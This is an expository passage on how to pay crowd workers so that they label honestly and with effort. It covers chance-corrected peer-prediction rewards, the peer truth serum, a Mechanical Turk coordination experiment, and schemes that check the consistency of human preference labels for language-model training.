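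Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, work out how large the bonus should be when some workers mind the effort more than others. In their model, a question has two possible answers. Every worker receives a small base payment for answering, plus a bonus, B, for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen worker. A worker who makes an effort is right with probability P_H, and one who doesn't is right with the lower probability P_L. Workers know their own cost of effort and how costs vary among the others. In equilibrium, they make the effort if their cost is below a threshold, c*, which satisfies

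c* = B × (P_H − P_L) × (2q − 1),

where q is the average accuracy of all workers. Effort makes a worker more accurate by P_H − P_L, and 2q − 1 is the rate at which extra accuracy turns into extra matches. If the other workers only guess, q is one half and accuracy earns nothing.

For example, suppose effort raises a worker's accuracy from 60% to 80% and costs the worker between zero and one cent. Low costs are more common than high ones (a share 2c − c² of workers have a cost below c). With a bonus of 5 cents, workers make the effort if it costs them less than half a cent, so 75% of them do. Getting everybody to make the effort takes a bonus of 1/(0.2 × 0.6), or 8.3 cents. This raises the average bonus paid per answer from 3.1 to 5.7 cents and average accuracy from 75% to 80%. Unless accuracy is very valuable, it may be better to pay the smaller bonus and accept that a quarter of the workers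 won't make the effort.

Comparing each answer with the majority answer of the other workers, instead of with one worker's answer, reduces the bonus needed to get workers to make an effort. If five others are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. A bonus of 5.7 cents is then enough for everybody to make the effort. Liu and Chen prove that comparing with the majority gets the same effort for less money if the group is large enough, although their proof approximates the chance of matching the majority. They also design a version for a buyer of labels who doesn't know the workers' costs of effort. Workers report these costs over a series of tasks, with an incentive to be truthful, and the buyer uses their reports to adjust the bonus.

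Liu and Chen assume that a worker who makes no effort still answers independently of the others and is right at least half the time, unlike the workers who type "dog". If such workers do no better than guess, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to make an effort. Liu and Chen also acknowledge that their model does not stop workers from colluding on one answer.

### Charging for a mismatch

A worker's reason to look depends on the difference between what a match and a mismatch pay. In the wolf example, that difference has to be 5.6 cents. A scheme could pay 5.6 cents for a match and nothing for a mismatch, or it could pay 2.8 cents for a match and deduct 2.8 cents for a mismatch. The first scheme pays an honest worker 3.8 cents per image on average. The second pays an average of one cent, which just covers the cost of looking.

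Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues (2013) studied this choice in *Dwelling on the Negative*, for workers who rank two objects. Ruling out negative payments raised the expected cost by a factor of two to five, assuming the payer could check whether a worker's accuracy was above a chosen level. They then showed that penalties make this check unnecessary, because less accurate workers choose not to take part, and that the expected cost is no higher than with the check.

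In the wolf example, too, a worker who is right only 60% of the time matches an honest partner 56% of the time. If a match earns 2.8 cents and a mismatch loses 2.8 cents, that worker earns an average of a third of a cent per image, less than the one cent that looking costs. Typing "dog" without looking earns nothing on average, so the worker has no reason to take the job.

People may not accept a job on which they can lose money. A base payment of 2.8 cents would prevent losses, but it would turn the second scheme back into the first, and typing "dog" would again earn 2.8 cents for no work. Penalties also don't change the incentive to collude, because workers who agree to always type "dog" never pay one.

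### Subtracting the matches that chance would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, pay only for agreement beyond what chance would produce. This takes workers who each label several images. In the simplest version of their reward, a worker earns 1 for giving the same answer as a partner on an image they share, minus 1 if that answer is also the one the partner gave on an unrelated image. (The original compares the worker's answer on a second image with the partner's answer on a third. The average is the same for workers who treat all images alike.)

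The correction restores the incentive that plain matching destroyed when only 10% of the images showed wolves. An honest partner types "wolf" on 26% of all images and "dog" on 74%, so these are the chances of a deduction:

| | Same answer on this image | Same answer on an unrelated image | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a wolf, types "wolf" | 0.385 | 0.26 | +0.125 |
| Sees a wolf, types "dog" | 0.615 | 0.74 | −0.125 |
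| Sees a dog, types "dog" | 0.784 | 0.74 | +0.044 |
| Sees a dog, types "wolf" | 0.216 | 0.26 | −0.044 |
| Types "dog" without looking | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |

A worker who sees a wolf is still more likely to match by typing "dog", but matches on "dog" often happen by chance, so they earn less. With two possible answers, workers now have an incentive to be honest as long as seeing a wolf makes it more likely than usual that the partner saw one too. This is true whenever both workers do better than guessing and the collection contains both animals.

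Two workers who always type "dog" match every time, but they earn zero because the deduction for chance agreement cancels every point they gain. A worker who picks labels by tossing a coin also averages zero, whatever the partner does.

The honest answers need more processing than before. Two workers who agree on "wolf" are right only 64% of the time, so if one matching pair were enough to confirm a tag, more than a third of the "wolf" tags would be wrong. The designer has to combine several answers and account for how rare wolves are, which was impossible when everybody typed "dog".

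The correction also changes what happens when some partners don't look. Under plain matching, their presence made looking less attractive and eventually counterproductive. With the correction, a partner who always types "dog" pays zero for any answer, so the gain from looking shrinks but never turns negative. The table returns to equal numbers of wolves and dogs and gives the smallest payment per point that makes looking worth one cent:

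| Partners who look | Plain matching | Chance-corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.6 cents | 5.6 cents |
| 90% | 8.9 cents | 6.2 cents |
| 70% | no payment is enough | 7.9 cents |
| 50% | no payment is enough | 11.1 cents |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, even if workers differ in ability, and that no other equilibrium pays more. If everybody reports the opposite of what they see, they earn as much as honest workers, but Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this too risky and unnatural to happen in practice. The proofs assume that there are only two possible answers, that workers don't know who their partners are, and that workers can't tell the images apart before looking at them. If a file name gave away which images were hard, workers might look only at the easy ones.

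Nobody looking at the images is still an equilibrium, because if all the partners type "dog", a worker earns zero whether or not the worker looks. Dasgupta and Ghosh remove this equilibrium by adding a few trusted people who always look and report honestly. A worker who reports honestly then earns something when paired with a trusted person and loses nothing when paired with anyone else, however few trusted people there are. The designer doesn't need to know which partners are trusted.

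But the payment has to grow as trustworthy people become scarcer. If looking costs a cent, 10% of the images show wolves, and one partner in a hundred is trustworthy, a point would have to be worth about $15 before a worker surrounded by people typing "dog" would look. The proof allows for this because the designer can raise the reward as far as necessary, but a real project may not have the budget.

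### Rare animals and unlucky workers

Honest workers earn little per image when one animal is rare. If a share w of the images show wolves and workers are right with probability q, the average reward is

2 × (2q − 1)² × w × (1 − w).

(The published formula leaves out the 2, which doesn't affect the argument.) With the 2 included and 80% accuracy, the formula gives 0.18 points when half the images show wolves, 0.065 when 10% do and 0.007 when 1% do. To cover one cent of effort, a point must therefore be worth 5.6 cents, 15 cents or $1.40, respectively.

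The average payment is one cent per image in each case, but it becomes less predictable. With 10% wolves, an honest worker gains a point on 22% of images and loses one on 16%. After 100 images, the worker still has roughly a 15% chance of a total below zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every reward so that nobody owes money, but at 15 cents a point this would make the labels about 16 times as expensive. Shnayder and Parkes simulated rewards of this kind on students' assessments of each other's work and compared how much the scores varied, because variability affects fairness and how well participants can learn from their scores.

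### A cut-off that holds, but not where the designer wants it

Graders who sort essays into "high" and "low" can drift until they all give the same answer when they are paid simply for matching. Frongillo and colleagues find that the chance-corrected reward reverses this drift in the same bell-curve model.

Suppose the designer announces a cut-off of 1, a strict standard that 24% of essays should pass. A grader whose impression is exactly 1 thinks there is a 66% chance that the partner says "low", so plain matching favours saying "low". But graders say "low" on 76% of all essays, and the correction subtracts that rate. "Low" then earns 0.66 − 0.76 = −0.10, while "high" earns 0.34 − 0.24 = +0.10. Graders with borderline impressions therefore say "high", and the cut-off falls below 1.

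The cut-off keeps falling until it reaches 0, where a borderline grader's partner is exactly as likely to say "low" as graders in general. In this model, the best reply to any cut-off is about a quarter of that cut-off, whereas under plain matching it was double. If a tenth of the graders adopt the best reply in each round, 45% of the essays pass after 24 rounds. The cut-off is stable at 0, and the graders' answers remain informative because "high" means better than average.

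The designer wanted "high" to mean excellent but can't enforce that meaning. Half the essays will end up rated "high", whatever standard the designer announces. When the bell curve is lopsided, the cut-off moves toward the longer tail, but there is still only one. If essays fall into three distinct clusters and graders make small enough errors, there are two stable cut-offs, one in each gap, and the designer can choose between them by announcing a nearby standard. The meaning of a tag like "crowded" would also depend on the collection. In a set of city scenes, it might apply only to the busiest half.

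Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for finer answers and merging them afterwards. Graders could choose among four grades, and neighbouring grades would also count as a match. In the bell-curve example, the cut-offs between the grades settle at −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The designer still can't move these cut-offs, but can choose which one separates "low" from "high", so that about 70%, 50% or 30% of the essays pass.

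### Why free-text tags fit less easily

Extending the correction from two answers to a dozen fixed categories is fairly straightforward. Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and others proposed in 2016, finds which pairs of answers occur together more often on the same task than on different tasks. Any such pair counts as a match, so a worker who says "wolf" could earn a point when a partner says "husky". With ten categories, there are 55 pairs to check, including each category with itself. But the tags that Weber and colleagues collected from the Google Image Labeler contained 4,958 different words, which make about 12 million pairs. Most of those pairs would occur too rarely to tell whether they go together.

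An image also has many good tags. When two workers choose between "wolf" and "dog", a mismatch means that one of them is wrong, but if one types "car" and the other "red", both may be right. The theory assumes one answer per person per image, whereas ESP Game players enter lists of words and stop at the first match, so the server never receives the rest of the list.

Even if each player typed a single word, subtracting chance agreement would do little to encourage specific tags. Suppose 40% of partners would type "car" for the picture of the red Ferrari and 10% would type "Ferrari", while 5% would type "car" and 0.1% "Ferrari" for an average image. After the deduction, "car" is worth 0.35 and "Ferrari" about 0.10. The correction removes the reward for typing "a" or "picture" on every image, but "car" is still a better choice than "Ferrari".

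Dividing by the chance of a match has a much larger effect. A reward called the peer truth serum pays 1/R for a match, where R is how often people give that answer across all tasks. The expected reward is then 0.4/0.05 = 8 for "car" and 0.1/0.001 = 100 for "Ferrari". Like the steepest rewards for rare words in the ESP Game, this one has the weakness that it depends on estimating very small frequencies correctly. If the frequencies are fixed in advance, two workers who agree to type the rarest word on the list also collect the highest reward every time.

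### What paid workers did

Shnayder and colleagues mentioned an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers coordinated on an uninformative equilibrium. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran it with 1,988 people in the United States and reported it in *Trick or Treat*. They used a story about Halloween instead of images. In the story, a group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, or type B, where 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown asks which kind it was and pays each child according to what all of them claim. The instructions made clear that children could claim either kind.

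The same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. On top of a $1 fee, they received their average reward per round, between 10 cents and $1.50. The researchers tested four rewards, each on just over 100 games:

| Reward | Games that ended with everyone claiming the same sweet | Games that ended with everyone honest |
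|---|---|---|
| A match pays $1.50 on M&M's and $1.20 on gummy bears | about 46% on M&M's | 5% |
| A match pays $1.50 on either | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Four players; if all agree, anyone gains by switching | not an equilibrium | none |
| Four players; if all agree, each gets only 15 cents | under 2% | none |

Honesty was an equilibrium under all four rewards. The second is almost exactly output agreement, and honest players would have averaged 98 cents. Gao and colleagues had hoped that paying the same for both sweets would make it hard for players to settle on one. But gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets, and players said afterwards that they had deliberately used this to coordinate, much as Schelling's subjects did.

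Jurca and Faltings designed the last two rewards to discourage unanimous answers, and they did. In theory, players should then have preferred honesty, at least under the fourth reward, where it paid 50 cents a round compared with 15 for unanimity. Instead, many players under the third reward answered almost at random, and 26% of those under the fourth ended up always claiming M&M's, although the rest of their group rarely did the same. Those players still averaged 57 cents, more than honest groups would have earned.

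Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two thirds of them were honest throughout. The table counts a game as honest only if every player in it was, which makes the contrast look more extreme than it is. Among individual players, between 15% and 20% were honest throughout under the first, third and fourth rewards, still far below two thirds. Some of the difference may come from playing alone, since people on flat pay had no claims by other players to imitate.

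Gao and colleagues point out that honesty took no effort in this experiment. The screen showed players their sweet, so telling the truth was the easiest thing to do unless the reward gave them a reason to consider alternatives. Labelling real images takes effort, so flat pay rewards people for not looking. Players also stayed in the same groups, whereas the ESP Game changed partners every two and a half minutes and allowed thousands of possible words. The experiment is strong evidence that people can find an uninformative equilibrium without talking when conditions make it easy, but it didn't test the chance-corrected reward.

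Matching did better in other experiments, which did involve effort. Huang and Fu, whose workers had rated pairs of sentences, later found that scoring workers against each other could produce even better results than scoring them against known answers. Telling workers that their answers would be used to judge others also improved their work. Under the payment models, this message should have no effect, because the worker's own reward doesn't depend on it.

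*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 ways of motivating Mechanical Turk workers, using 1,233 observations. The workers analysed content by answering questions about it. Some read an appeal to do the right thing or saw a photograph with a personal message. Others could earn money for accuracy or for agreeing with other workers, or lose money for being wrong or disagreeing. Most of these methods had weak effects, but accuracy improved under the schemes that combined money with a reason to think about what other workers would answer.

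Two schemes, the penalty for disagreement and the Bayesian truth serum, were clearly ahead in the researchers' summary, which Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes. The truth serum asks people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. According to Gao and colleagues, the experiment used a description of the truth serum to frame a financial incentive, so the scheme may have succeeded more because of what workers read than because of the formula.

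The reward for agreement wasn't among the top schemes, although in the effort condition it gives the same incentive as an equal penalty for disagreement. People often dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, which could explain the difference. If so, penalties have an advantage beyond the savings that Witkowski and colleagues calculated. But the 1,233 observations were split among 14 schemes, an average of fewer than 90 each, which isn't many for ranking them.

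Rewarding agreement beyond chance can also correct a mistake that workers share. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested the peer truth serum on Mechanical Turk, including on a counting task where a suggested number pulled people's answers toward it. It reports that the bonus corrected such biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%. The bonus is smaller for matching on answers close to the suggestion, because everybody expects those answers. Plain matching would have encouraged workers to converge on the suggested number.

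### When only a high score counts

The guarantees so far concern a worker's average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that these guarantees no longer apply when pay isn't proportional to the score. For example, many employers pay a bonus only to workers who score above a cut-off, and student graders care more about their letter grade than their numerical score.

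Under the peer truth serum, if 10% of images show wolves and 26% of labels are "wolf", a match on "wolf" pays 1/0.26 = 3.8 and a match on "dog" pays 1/0.74 = 1.4. An honest worker averages 1.17 per image, compared with 1.00 for a worker who always types "wolf". But the honest worker earns the top reward of 3.8 on only 10% of images, compared with 26% for the other worker. If a bonus went only to top scores and depended on a single image, typing "wolf" without looking would be the better strategy.

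Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test than a higher average score. For every possible score, an honest worker should be at least as likely to reach it as a worker who reports in any other way. Honesty is then the best choice for any worker who prefers a higher score, whatever the bonus rule. Because each image has only two outcomes, a match or a miss, plain matching passes this test as long as a worker's own signal is also the partner's most likely one. That condition doesn't hold when wolves are rare, so plain matching fails. None of the rewards Zhang and colleagues examined passes without strong assumptions about what workers see.

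A simple repair is to pay by lottery, with the score setting the chance of winning. If scores run from 0 to 3.8, a worker with a score of 1.4 wins a fixed prize with probability 1.4/3.8, or about 37%. Because the prize is fixed, only the chance of winning matters, and honesty gives the best chance, 30% on average compared with 26% for always typing "wolf". The drawback is that the outcome depends mostly on luck, so careful workers will often earn less than careless ones. Dividing the images into groups and holding a separate lottery for each reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it.

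Enforced agreement, a new reward proposed for questions with two answers, fixes in advance how often each answer will count. Suppose the rule is five wolves and five dogs in every ten images. If a worker types "dog" ten times, the system changes five of those answers to "wolf" at random before scoring. Workers therefore gain nothing by typing "dog" more often than the evidence supports. They can influence only which images count as wolves, so they do best by naming the ones that look like wolves. In simulations, this reward usually responded more reliably to effort than the other rewards that passed the test, even when the designer didn't know the true proportions and enforced equal numbers. With more than two answers, honest workers still earn the highest average reward, but the stronger guarantee no longer holds.

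### Paying people to compare language-model answers

Companies that train language models pay people to say which of two replies they prefer, and train the models on these choices. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that more than 20% of the preferences in many datasets are noise. Paying workers for matching each other's choices is a doubtful way to reduce this noise, because two careful people may prefer different replies. A worker who honestly reported an unusual taste would earn less than one who guessed what most people like.

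Liu and colleagues propose checking whether workers give the same answer when a comparison is repeated. In their model, a careless worker chooses at random, so the answers would match only half the time. A careful worker's answers should match more often, even if nobody else shares the preference.

The scheme depends on careless labellers choosing at random. Someone who always picks the first reply is perfectly consistent, just as two players who always type "dog" agree perfectly. Swapping the order of the replies would expose a labeller who always picks the first one, but not one who always picks the longer reply or copies a language model's choice.

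They also compare two ways of turning the consistency score into pay: a bonus for scores above a cut-off, and pay that rises in proportion to the score. For each, they measure how much worse off the company is than if it could observe the quality of the work directly. With n checked answers, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under proportional pay. Going from 100 checked answers to 10,000 cuts the loss about 14-fold under the bonus and 100-fold under proportional pay. No other form of contract shrinks the loss at a faster rate than proportional pay.
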